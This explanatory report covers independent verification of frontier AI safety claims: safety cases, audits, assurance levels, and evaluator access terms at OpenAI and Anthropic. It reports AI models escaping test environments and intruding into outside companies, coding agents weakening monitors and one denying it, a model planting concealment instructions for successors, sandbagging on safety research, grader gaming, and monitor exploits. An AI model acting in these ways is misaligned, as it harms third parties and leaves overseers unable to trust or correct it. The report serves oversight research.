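# Independent verification of frontier AI safety claims and cooperation among the states that host the AI supply chain

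## What developers claim, who checks it, and where AI is made

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the systems that companies build on them. Developers of these models make safety claims, such as that a model cannot help an amateur produce a pathogen, or that its safeguards will stop a criminal from using it to break into a bank. Independent verification is a check of such a claim by a body that the developer does not own, direct or pay according to its findings. It is still rare because most of the evidence stays inside the company. Governments would face a related problem if several states agreed to limit what anyone may train or deploy, since each would want to know whether the others kept to the limit. The states that host the developers, chip factories and data centres have much of the leverage.

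### From training run to product

"General-purpose" means that one model can write text, program, interpret images and operate a computer, whereas older software did a single job. "Frontier" means that a model is close to the best available, but how close depends on the definition. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) sets the limit at one year behind the best performance on a broad range of tests, so an unchanged model can drop out of the category as others improve.

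Each model is a neural network, made of layers of simple processing nodes joined by connections of varying strength. The numbers that record those strengths are called weights. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes. No programmer writes the model's abilities into it, so its developer, like everyone else, has to test it to find out what it can do.

Developers train a model in stages that overlap in practice, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a scientific assessment that governments initiated and more than 100 independent experts helped to write. They first collect and clean vast amounts of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they run the model through billions or trillions of examples, which takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips and produces a base model with broad knowledge. In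 post-training, they train the base model further on selected material, reward the outputs they want and penalise the others, alternating this with tests until the results are good enough. Many current models also learn to write out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Developers save copies of the model during training, known as checkpoints, and the results of testing one checkpoint strictly apply only to that checkpoint.

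The public mostly uses AI systems rather than bare models. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that OpenAI built around several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, web access and other components. A system can also include filters that block harmful requests and software that lets a model plan, use tools and pursue a goal over many steps. People call a model with such software an agent. Some developers publish a model's weights so that anyone can download and run it. Those developers cannot recall the model afterwards, and users can remove its safeguards more easily. Other developers keep the weights closed and offer access through an app or a programming interface. A company can also use a model internally long before any customer sees it, and it usually keeps changing the system after release.

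People use the word "compute" loosely for the chips and everything needed to run them. Training compute is narrower. It is the total number of arithmetic operations that go into training a model, and the unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is roughly one addition or multiplication of two numbers. (FLOP per second is a different quantity, the speed of a chip.) The total comes from a multiplication:

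training compute = number of chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed actually achieved × seconds of training

As an illustration, 50,000 chips that can each perform 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second would perform about 1.6 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP if they ran at 40% of that speed for 90 days. This measure appeals to people who want to write a limit into an agreement, because an inspector could in principle count the things it depends on. But it is an imperfect proxy for danger. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since early 2025 improvements have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use. Developers can also train a small model on the outputs of a larger one, which cheaply passes on much of the larger model's ability. Brundage and colleagues prefer to define the frontier by what models can do, since capability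 bears more directly on risk, but someone then has to measure that capability.

### Four kinds of claim

The simplest safety claim to state is that a model lacks a dangerous ability, such as guiding a novice through making a weapon or finding and exploiting a new software flaw without help. This claim becomes harder to make as models improve. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* records that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons.

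A developer in that position has to claim instead that its safeguards work, meaning that the model declines certain requests and filters catch others. How well they work is a matter of degree. Attackers find it harder than they used to, but a user can still sometimes obtain harmful output by rephrasing a request or breaking it into smaller steps. A statement that safeguards "work" omits which attackers they stop and how often.

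In a claim about conduct, the developer asserts that the model does not act against its instructions. This could be true even of a model with dangerous abilities and no safeguards. The failure that worries specialists most is scheming, which the evaluator Apollo Research, in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), describes as AI models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, said there was fairly strong evidence that current models do not game their tasks to pursue very long-term goals beyond the task itself. He also said that such results are difficult to generalize beyond the particular setting of the test.

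Finally, a company may claim that it followed its own safety policy. Twelve companies published or updated such policies in 2025. Testing the model cannot show whether the company ran the tests it promised, or whether its monitoring covers every copy of the model used inside the company. A checker needs internal records and conversations with staff to establish that.

### Who does the checking

Developers still do most of the checking themselves. Their staff know the model best and have full access to it. But the company also wants to release a product, and Brundage and colleagues describe pressure on safety teams to narrow their questions or sign off early to meet a launch date. The public reads the results in a system card, a report released with the model, which may give few details of how the company reached them.

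A developer can also arrange a test by an outside body, which brings knowledge the company may lack but works on the company's terms. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, disclosed how its assessment of OpenAI's Astra model went in 2026. NPR reported that the two had agreed on five business days, but SecureBio got four and reduced the scope of its assessment. The voluntary disclosure standard SecureBio follows gives 20 business days as the minimum an independent evaluation often needs.

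In an independent evaluation, the evaluator chooses the questions and methods, and publishes the results whether or not the developer likes them. Until recently, evaluators with this freedom usually had little access to the models. Brundage and colleagues report that in December 2025 most outside evaluators saw no more of a model than an ordinary user did. A few government bodies had more access. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and found problems, which the developers then fixed. Embedded evaluators are a newer attempt to combine freedom with access, with staff who work inside the developer and can use its internal systems and question its people.

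An audit of a frontier developer covers the whole organisation, with deep access to information that the public never sees. It combines what Brundage and colleagues call verification, which confirms whether a specific claim is true (a figure for training compute, for instance), with evaluation, which measures or analyses the properties of a model, a system or the company that runs it. Audits extend beyond the model because harm can arise without any release. Apollo Research noted in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that outside tests usually took place on the final checkpoint, shortly before the public launch. By then, a misaligned model might have been at work inside the company for a long time. Developers could not solve the problem simply by publishing everything. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), some of the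 information could help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive.

Brundage and colleagues propose four assurance levels for how much confidence an audit justifies, based on its access, depth and duration. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides, while an audit at the highest level could rule out significant deception. They consider the lowest level the best that current practice achieves, and cite as one of its first examples a review of an Anthropic risk report by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models. They judge that the two highest levels are not yet feasible. Some of the paper's many co-authors work at METR, Apollo Research and other bodies that would carry out such audits, so its call for more auditing comes partly from people who would do the work. This is less reason to doubt its description of how little access outsiders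 had at the end of 2025, since limited access also weakens the co-authors' own past work.

### The supply chain in outline

The computing power used to train AI depends on a long supply chain. Chip designers design the processors, and fabrication plants produce them using machines built by other companies. Memory makers supply the components that hold data and feed it to the processors. Data centres house, power and cool the hardware, and developers own or rent that capacity. Brackett (2026), in *Supply chain*, a brief for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, also includes raw materials, software, networking and data, and warns that too broad a definition makes it hard to set priorities while too narrow a one misses risks. A supply-chain state is one whose territory or companies provide something in this chain. A stage with very few suppliers is a chokepoint, because their home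 states can restrict everyone downstream. Brackett singles out Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company for its outsize importance in making advanced chips. The United States already exploits such dependence through export controls, which require a government licence before specified goods or technology may leave the country, and it coordinates with allies on chips and minerals under an initiative named Pax Silica. These tools were built largely for commercial and military competition, but states could also use them to uphold a joint boundary, meaning a limit on AI development or use that several states adopt together and undertake to enforce.

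### Why verification became urgent in 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its models had entered the systems of three outside companies months earlier, after a contractor connected a test environment to the internet by mistake. In August OpenAI paused frontier training and moved resources to safety, as Heath (2026) reported in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), used *We Must Pace the Frontier* to call for slower progress and commit his company to embedded evaluators. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outsiders similar access. The same month an OpenAI research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet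 access, and the company stopped training its most capable models for 11 days, until 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 29 September executives of six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the US government's new official term for artificial intelligence). The signatories agreed to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the text does not name a common auditor or a single method of testing, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes. By mid-November both Anthropic and OpenAI had agreements with outside evaluators.

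Freedman and Hadfield (2026), who advocate independent verification, argue in *AI labs shouldn't be allowed to grade their own homework* that the public knows of these events only because the companies chose to report them. The OpenAI case only partly supports this claim, because Hugging Face's own security team had noticed suspicious activity. The Anthropic case supports it more strongly, since nobody detected those intrusions when they happened. The Straits Times later reported in *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) that OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. California alleges 80 incidents of lost control in a lawsuit that ITPro describes in *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Outsiders have no ready way to reconcile these figures, because the first counts organisations notified and the second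 counts alleged incidents.

Amodei calls embedded evaluators the key step for making any promise to slow down verifiable. He also wants democratic governments to seek coordination with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how difficult it is to verify compliance. A company can let evaluators into its offices, and a legislature can require it to, but no legislature can require the same of states, whose data centres may be military secrets. The two questions to answer are therefore how an outsider can know that a developer's claim is true and how one state can know that another is keeping to a limit.

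## Turning a safety claim into something that can be checked

OpenAI wrote in September 2026 that decisions about AI development need to draw on evidence that outsiders can examine for themselves, according to Engadget's *OpenAI reveals more instances of concerning AI model behaviors during testing*. The claim "the model is safe" is too vague to check against such evidence, because no particular result would show it to be false. To make such a claim testable, the developer has to specify the system, the conditions of use, the harm, the threshold and the result that would refute the claim.

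*Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, gives the example claim "this model cannot meaningfully assist with biological weapons development". The claim names a harm but little else that a checker would need. The table uses invented figures to show how a developer might complete it.

| Part of the claim | As first stated | In a form that someone could test |
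|---|---|---|
| System | "This model" | One named checkpoint, with web search switched on |
| Conditions of use | None | Members of the public using the app, with all safeguards active |
| Harm | "Meaningfully assist" | Help that enables people without laboratory training to complete a harmless task, which experts chose as a stand-in for a difficult step |
| Threshold | None | A success rate no more than 5 percentage points above that of a similar group using only a search engine |
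| Refuting result | None | A gap of more than 5 points in a trial large enough to measure it reliably |

The new version is narrower than the old one. It covers only novices, so the model could pass and still help a trained biologist. It also assumes the safeguards are active, but a thief who copied the weights could remove them. And no experiment can establish that 5 points is the right limit, because that depends on how much risk people are willing to accept. To support one broad assurance, a developer therefore needs several precise claims and an argument that connects them.

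### How a safety case joins claims to evidence

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Its author divides a top claim into sub-claims that, if all true, would make the top claim true or at least very likely. The author then divides each sub-claim further or attaches evidence to it, and writes down the assumptions behind each step. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (Balesni, Hobbhahn et al., 2024) sketches how a developer could argue in this way that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe through scheming.

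For the biological example, the top claim might be that releasing the system to the public does not materially raise the risk of an attack. One sub-claim would be that the safeguards block nearly all dangerous requests, supported by the results of attempts to defeat them. Another would be that a novice would remain below the threshold even with the help that gets through, which the trial in the table could support. The developer would also have to argue that nobody can steal the weights, and that staff would notice and close any new way around the safeguards. If the security argument failed, the safeguards would not protect against someone who stole the weights, however well they had performed in tests.

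Laying the argument out like this lets a critic say exactly where it fails, whether because the evidence is wrong or because it doesn't support the conclusion. A safety case is much less useful against a danger its author never thought of, since the argument won't cover it and a reader will see no gap. The author is normally the developer, so an outside reviewer has to ask which sub-claims are missing as well as whether the listed ones hold.

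Safety cases are starting to affect how companies run their models. OpenAI plans to require a safety case on monitoring for every category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026).

### Four claims about subversion

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced in November that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They will investigate whether models try to subvert their own alignment or control mechanisms, or those of their successors. Alignment mechanisms are methods developers use to make a model pursue the goals they intend. Control mechanisms, such as monitors and access limits, are meant to contain a model that pursues other goals.

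The investigation is organised around four claims that first appeared in Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026). Apollo argues that a developer must be able to make all four with confidence to continue developing frontier AI safely. The wording in OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by the blogger Mowshowitz in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), differs slightly, and some of the differences change what an assessor would have to show.

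#### Training did not reward subversion

In reinforcement learning, a grader (a program or another model) scores what the model does, and the algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. An assessor would want to know whether deceiving the grader or interfering with oversight ever earned a higher score. Apollo Research, in *All Science Papers*, describes a training-run assessment that can cover intermediate checkpoints, records of the model's attempts at training tasks, the reward signals and the developer's response to warning signs. The claim would gain support if subversive attempts consistently scored no better than honest ones and the developer had fixed any exceptions. Evidence that the developer kept training on a task that regularly rewarded subversion would refute it.

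Bad behaviour during training is not enough to refute the claim. Engadget reported that GPT-5.6 Sol had repeatedly added instructions telling its future iterations how to conceal mistakes. Astera's *Модель OpenAI сама добавляла инструкции об отказе от ограничений*, a Russian-language report on what appears to be the same finding, counts 27 cases and calls them rare. They came from a separate training run whose results OpenAI did not use in the final model. To test the claim about training, an assessor would still need to know how the grader had scored those 27 attempts.

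Reward records also cannot show everything the model learned. Apollo Research cites joint work with OpenAI in which models increasingly favoured the grader's preferences over users' instructions during reinforcement learning. Favouring a grader is very different from sabotaging a monitor, but a model might carry a habit into a situation that no training task covered. An assessor could read every reward record and still not know whether this would happen.

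#### Strong tests do not bring it out

Apollo's version of the claim is that strong evaluations and red teaming (deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour) suggest that the model has no propensity for subversion. OpenAI's version is that these tests do not elicit subversion. An assessor can settle OpenAI's version by running the tests, because it is only about their results. Apollo's version is about the model itself, which means the tests can support it but not prove it. Both versions depend on what counts as "strong", so the parties should agree on that before they see the results.

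Evidence for the claim would come from varied tests, run on several checkpoints by people trying to make the model fail. A repeatable case of the model undermining its oversight without being instructed to would refute either version of the claim.

A clean result is harder to interpret, since a model may recognise a test. In *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)*, Apollo Research found that GPT-5 reasoned about how its work would be graded in 48% of samples and showed awareness of an alignment test in 14%. Apollo therefore could not rule out that the model behaved better under test than elsewhere. However, it found no consistent link between this awareness and deception within individual test environments, so the figures do not show that GPT-5 was behaving well because it was being tested. Apollo also assessed GPT-5.6 Sol against recent OpenAI models and earlier checkpoints,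 according to its *Scheming research*. Such a comparison can show whether a model is worse than its predecessors, but not whether it is safe, because the predecessors may not have been safe either.

#### It has not occurred in internal use

This is a claim about past events, so a single case refutes it. To support it, a developer would need complete records of how its staff and agents had used the model, and a search thorough enough to find any attempt that had occurred.

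OpenAI's disclosures make the claim hard to defend for some models. In October 2026, OpenAI reported that two coding agents, running on GPT-6.1 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, had weakened its monitoring during ordinary engineering work, and that one of them denied it when the user asked. According to Help Net Security, OpenAI does not know whether the models failed to understand why monitoring matters or tend to evade it. Whether these cases count as attempted subversion depends on whether "attempted" requires intent.

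The claim has to state in advance whether it defines the behaviour it rules out by effect or by intention. A definition by effect, such as any unauthorised weakening of a monitor, is easier to check, but it will include some honest mistakes. Intention is closer to what people fear, but defining the behaviour that way lets the developer explain almost any incident as confusion. The definition by effect is better for an outside check, since the assessor can still report separately what is known about motive.

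A less obvious case is OpenAI's tests of whether Astra works less effectively on safety research, quoted at length in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*. OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as capabilities work. Astra met about 10% of the hidden marking criteria on tasks described as safety research and about 16% on those described as capabilities work. Poor work on safety research could weaken the alignment of later models, which would bring it within Apollo's definition. But Marcus Williams, whom Mowshowitz also quotes, said there was no evidence that the underperformance was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model treated the tasks as suspect and avoided refusing openly.

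#### Reasoning behind it would be detectable

The two wordings differ most on detection. Apollo wrote that subversive reasoning "would be detected", while OpenAI's term is "detectable". Reasoning is detectable if it leaves a trace that someone could read. Apollo's stronger claim also requires that a monitor is running on that copy of the model and raises an alarm, and that a person responds, all of which are needed to protect anybody.

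Some evidence suggests that models cannot easily disguise their chain of thought. Shivam's *Future AI models may lie to appear safe in tests* describes an experiment by OpenAI and several universities with 13 models and more than 13,000 tasks. The researchers told each model to change how it expressed its reasoning, for instance by avoiding certain words, and success rates ranged from 0.1% to about 15.4%. The newest OpenAI model tested, GPT-5.2, is well behind those OpenAI now uses internally. The experiment also tested whether models could change their written reasoning when told to, so it does not establish that this reasoning is complete.

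The Astra findings are evidence against the claim. In most of the sessions where OpenAI's researchers first noticed the problem, the chain of thought contained no obvious decision to underperform, and the monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. If this was subversion, it refutes the claim for that model. Even if it was something milder, it shows that a model can work badly, in a way its developer cares about, without leaving a clear trace.

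Monitors can also have faults. METR and Redwood Research found several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's monitoring during a three-week review in the summer of 2026, according to CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed those that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes. An assessor can measure how many known examples a monitor catches but will remain uncertain how many unknown ones it misses, because nobody has a list of them.

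#### How the claims depend on one another

A clean record of internal use is only as good as the detection behind it. Suppose an assessor begins by thinking there is a 20% chance that a model has attempted subversion, and then finds nothing in the records. If monitoring would have revealed an attempt 90% of the time, the remaining chance is

(0.20 × 0.10) ÷ (0.20 × 0.10 + 0.80) ≈ 2%

If monitoring would have revealed it only half the time, the remaining chance is about 11%. The records are identical in both cases, so the weight given to Apollo's finding on internal use should depend largely on its finding on detection.

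Even if all four claims were true, they would not quite prove that a model is safe to develop further. Three of them concern what happened in training, tests and past use, and a more capable successor might behave differently in situations that none of these covered. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI and Apollo have limited the access to particular models and periods, so the findings will apply only to those.

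### Confirming the developer's work or using other methods

The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes two ways an outsider can check a developer's conclusion. A confirmatory assessment evaluates the developer's own tests and reasoning, while a robustness assessment investigates the same question independently, using different methods.

The most direct way to confirm a result is to replicate it. The assessor runs the developer's test again with the same prompts and scoring, usually focusing on results that are surprising or close to a threshold. This can reveal programming errors, or a score that changes when someone rewords a prompt slightly. Replication requires full documentation and a nearly identical version of the model, and results will still vary somewhat because models do not give the same answer every time.

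In a methodology review, reviewers check whether the test measures the right thing. A hacking exercise, for example, may measure skill at puzzles better than the ability to attack a real network. Reviewers can find that weakness without running the test, but they will miss errors that appear only when it runs. In a holistic review, they read the whole argument, often in the form of a safety case, from evidence to conclusion and look for weak inferences and unstated assumptions.

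In all of these, the developer still largely chooses the question, so a company could pass a confirmatory assessment with a well-run test that misses the main danger. Robustness assessments are better at finding such omissions. They include adversarial testing, in which assessors try to get around safeguards as an attacker would. But an outsider who finds nothing may have had less time or a less capable setup than the developer. If the outsider and the developer reach different results, somebody has to review both methods to find out why. High-stakes claims therefore need both kinds of assessment.

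The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for models far from a dangerous threshold, and that models near one might benefit from both. This saves effort, but the developer often measures that distance itself, and an outsider might want to test the measurement by other means. The Forum's report describes practices that its member companies use or are considering, and in its account developers decide when to bring in assessors and how deeply they should look.

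The agreements OpenAI announced in November include examples of both approaches. ITPro reports that Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment evaluations, which is close to a methodology review. METR will set its own priorities when it searches OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run for misaligned behaviour. Goodfire's researchers will help monitor and debug training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's staff. This resembles another function the Forum describes, in which an outsider adds expertise or capacity and focuses less on evaluating a claim. Mowshowitz thinks it looks a lot like contract work, although Goodfire will also publish findings.

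Readers can easily mistake one kind of assessment for another. After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI and METR each published a report. METR (2026) said that it had not seen OpenAI's report before publication and that confirming the claims in it was out of scope. OpenAI drew partly on METR's investigation for its own report, so the two are not always independent sources where they agree.

### Auditing the whole company

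Brundage and colleagues propose a frontier AI audit in which the auditor verifies the developer's claims and also evaluates its practices against relevant standards. They want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, information security and social effects such as addiction to AI.

A component can pass its test while the organisation remains unsafe. For example, a model may refuse every dangerous request while poor security lets a criminal copy its weights. Brundage and colleagues call a wrong conclusion drawn by treating one part as representative of the whole an "abstraction error". They ask auditors to consider digital systems, computing hardware and governance together, including models that a company uses only internally.

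At AAL-1, the lowest of the four AI Assurance Levels, an auditor depends mostly on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about the properties of a particular system. At AAL-2, the auditor needs more non-public information, relies less on the company's statements, and takes a broader view of risks across the company. At AAL-3 and AAL-4, auditors take progressively less for granted and assess the full range of relevant systems and processes, which would let an AAL-4 audit rule out significant deception. An auditor may need access to model internals, training processes, records of how the company allocates its computing power, governance records and interviews with staff, and should receive more of this access at higher levels.

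The time available also limits what an auditor can establish. SecureBio had four business days to assess Astra. METR and Redwood had three weeks with one researcher each, and Apollo is to have four months with six researchers. More time lets an auditor follow up a surprising result, but it does not by itself raise the level of assurance if the company still selects most of the evidence.

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the baseline for every frontier developer and want the companies with the most advanced models to reach AAL-2 soon. They regard AAL-1 as the peak of current practice, so under their baseline other developers would accept what the most open ones already do. That is realistic, but some claims need more than AAL-1. For example, an auditor who depends on a company's own records can hardly establish that no model has ever attempted subversion within the company.

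An audit can also go out of date within days or weeks as the company changes its models and software. The paper therefore recommends that each finding list the conditions under which it holds and lapse automatically when those conditions change. It also recommends combining periodic examinations of things that change slowly, such as safety culture, with reviews after major releases or incidents and continuous automated monitoring of whatever changes fastest.

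### Compliance with a policy and the quality of the policy

An auditor needs a standard to judge a company's conduct against, and the company's own safety framework is the easiest choice. *Third-Party Compliance Reviews for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* examines reviews in which an independent party assesses whether a company is following its framework. These reviews can make the company more likely to comply and can reassure people inside and outside it, but they also cost money, create information security risks and may damage the company's reputation. The paper argues that practices from other industries can reduce these problems, and offers versions of the review ranging from minimalist to comprehensive.

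A compliance review can start without agreement on what a good framework should contain, and it can uncover failures. OpenAI, for example, has acknowledged that it had a gap in enforcing its monitoring requirements on workloads launched by its agents. A reviewer who compared those requirements with the company's practice might have found the gap earlier.

A developer can comply fully with a weak policy. One developer might promise only to test each model once before public release, and do so every time. Another might promise to test every checkpoint before its own staff can use it, and miss one in fifty. A compliance review would pass the first developer and fault the second, although the second probably takes more care. If customers or politicians looked only at the verdict, developers would have a reason to promise less.

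An outside standard avoids part of this problem, because a developer cannot rewrite it shortly before a release. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to use not only the company's stated policies but also regulations and industry best practice. For many technical questions, though, little of either exists yet. The Frontier Model Forum noted in August 2025 that evaluations of dangerous capabilities lacked technical standards, which made results from different assessors hard to compare. Best practice is also an undemanding test if every company in the industry does something poorly, and legal standards can be weak or out of date.

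Auditors should report separately on whether the company kept its promises and whether those promises were adequate. Whether the company kept them is a question of fact, but judging their adequacy also requires deciding how much risk is acceptable, and the company that profits from the release should not make that decision alone.

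## Giving the verifier access and the right to publish

An auditor has to see what a developer did to judge whether it kept its promises, and outsiders gain little from the audit unless the auditor can publish it. The developer controls both access and publication. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) warns that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time, which can make their work less rigorous. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means in practice.

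### What each step of access lets an outsider test

The lowest level of access is the public interface. With an ordinary customer's account, an outsider can test claims about the product as sold, such as whether it refuses to help with a weapon. They can also show that a model has a dangerous ability, but not that it lacks one, because a refusal looks the same whether or not the model could have answered. Even a test of safeguards requires access to the version that the claim describes. When OpenAI released GPT-5.5, it said that the final configuration blocked every verified serious attempt to get round its cyber safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute could not properly test that configuration, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), so the public had to rely on OpenAI's own claim.

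The next level of access is to a "helpful-only" model, which developers can train to answer any request, however harmful. If this model also fails at a dangerous task, the evaluator has much better evidence that the ability is missing. The result also indicates what a thief could do with stolen weights. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), outside groups working on cybersecurity and biosafety tested its models with and without safeguards. OpenAI also asked a panel of specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help an expert and a novice.

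A score can show that a model failed a test, but the model's raw chain of thought, its unedited reasoning, may show that it failed on purpose. OpenAI says this access has helped assessors find cases of scheming and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming on a test). Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI provided the raw reasoning of their most capable internal models for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Assessors need this level of access to test whether a monitor could detect subversive reasoning.

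With access to checkpoints, which are saved copies of a model, an evaluator can run the same test on several of them to find out when a behaviour appeared, or whether it faded after the developer tried to train it away. Checkpoints also let the evaluator test models that the developer's staff already use but customers may never see.

Training data and logs are the evidence for checking past events, such as whether training rewarded subversion or whether a model attempted it inside the company. After testing GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, METR warned that further training might teach models to evade monitoring better. It added that a traditional pre-release evaluation cannot rule this out, because that would require deep access to internal systems.

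An outsider with source code can check whether a monitor works as the company describes. In their summer review at OpenAI, METR and Redwood had access to internal code, documentation and some technical staff. CNA reported that they found an exploit agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, and a possible way for Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to escape its security limits and do anything its user is allowed to do. An outsider who could only send prompts to a public model would have had little chance of finding either.

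Interviews with staff can reveal what nobody wrote down, such as why a team ignored an alert or which test result its members distrust. Evaluators need interviews most when checking claims about safety culture and about whether people follow the company's policy. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that employees help assessors find their own blind spots.

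### Terms at OpenAI and Anthropic

In November 2025 OpenAI published excerpts from its contracts with outside assessors. The assessors had to get written approval before publishing research, and the definition of confidential information included their own work product. The contracts made an exception for noncommercial research based on the publicly released version of a model.

METR also needed OpenAI's approval for its test of GPT-5.6 Sol, in which the model cheated so often that METR did not trust its main measurement. METR worked under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams reviewed its post. Both sides informally understood that the review was only for confidential material, and METR says it did not change its conclusions or tone as a result. But OpenAI could legally block conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, so METR told readers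 not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

The table compares the June terms with two later sets, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The Anthropic terms come from NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The OpenAI terms come from Mowshowitz, UA.News and Boise State Public Radio.

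| | METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Anthropic and METR, 15 October 2026 | OpenAI and Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, 16 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team size | METR gave no figure | Six METR employees | Six people from Apollo; unclear for the others |
| Duration | METR gave no figure | No end date reported | Four months for Apollo; unclear for the others |
| Access | Final checkpoint, a version without refusals, raw chain of thought, written answers to a questionnaire | Internal systems, roughly as Anthropic's own risk assessors have them | Depends on the assessment; can include checkpoints, source code, training data, monitoring systems and staff |
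| Excluded | Internal systems | Customer data, legally privileged information, model architecture | For Apollo, anything outside the agreed claims, models and periods; for all four, internal Slack messages, according to Von Arx |
| Who selects the evaluator | OpenAI | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Who selects interviewees | No interviews listed | Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR | OpenAI, although Apollo can suggest people |
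| Redactions | OpenAI reviewed the whole post | Narrow categories only; METR can dispute a redaction in public | For Apollo, confidential information, including evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable |
| Veto | Yes, over conclusions that depended on non-public information | None over findings on risks, incidents and practices | None reported over Apollo's conclusions, but a special rule covers information from employees |

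Anthropic's terms are broader than OpenAI's, but some of OpenAI's allow detailed study of a single question. For example, METR can sample checkpoints and read training and monitoring records from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. This may be enough to test a claim about that run, but it would not show what happened elsewhere in the company.

### Anthropic's three tiers

Anthropic is dividing its outside evaluators into three tiers. Evaluators in the first tier investigate a narrow question and need Anthropic's approval to publish. SecureBio, which is in this tier, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. Evaluators in the second tier receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which the evaluators may challenge in public. Evaluators in the third tier have similar publication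 rights and employee-like access. METR is the only evaluator in this tier so far.

The evaluators with the least access are therefore also the least free to publish. Anthropic has a good reason to read SecureBio's text first, because a detailed account of what a model knows about pathogens could aid misuse. But Anthropic doesn't need a general right of approval to remove dangerous details, and readers of a first-tier report cannot know whether it rejected a harsher draft. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and wider publication rights after the current review.

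Even METR cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the model architecture (the neural network's design). Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for other companies. The company says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. METR's six-person team also works in isolation from the rest of METR, including colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. This makes leaks less likely, but the team cannot ask those colleagues to check a surprising result.

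Critics object that Anthropic both chooses its evaluators and sets the limits on their work. A company could choose a sympathetic evaluator, or decline to renew an agreement with one that had embarrassed it. It could also hide the worst evidence from the evaluator, and so have no need to edit the report. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* describes concern among researchers and evaluators about the influence leading labs have by limiting publication and controlling access.

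Anthropic says it looks for evaluators with deep expertise, no shares in the company and no financial or operational dependence on it. Its dealings with METR also count somewhat in its favour. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February risk report and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion and relied on a survey that was weak evidence. Anthropic still gave METR more access five months later. This suggests that the company currently tolerates criticism, but the next evaluator has no guarantee of the same treatment.

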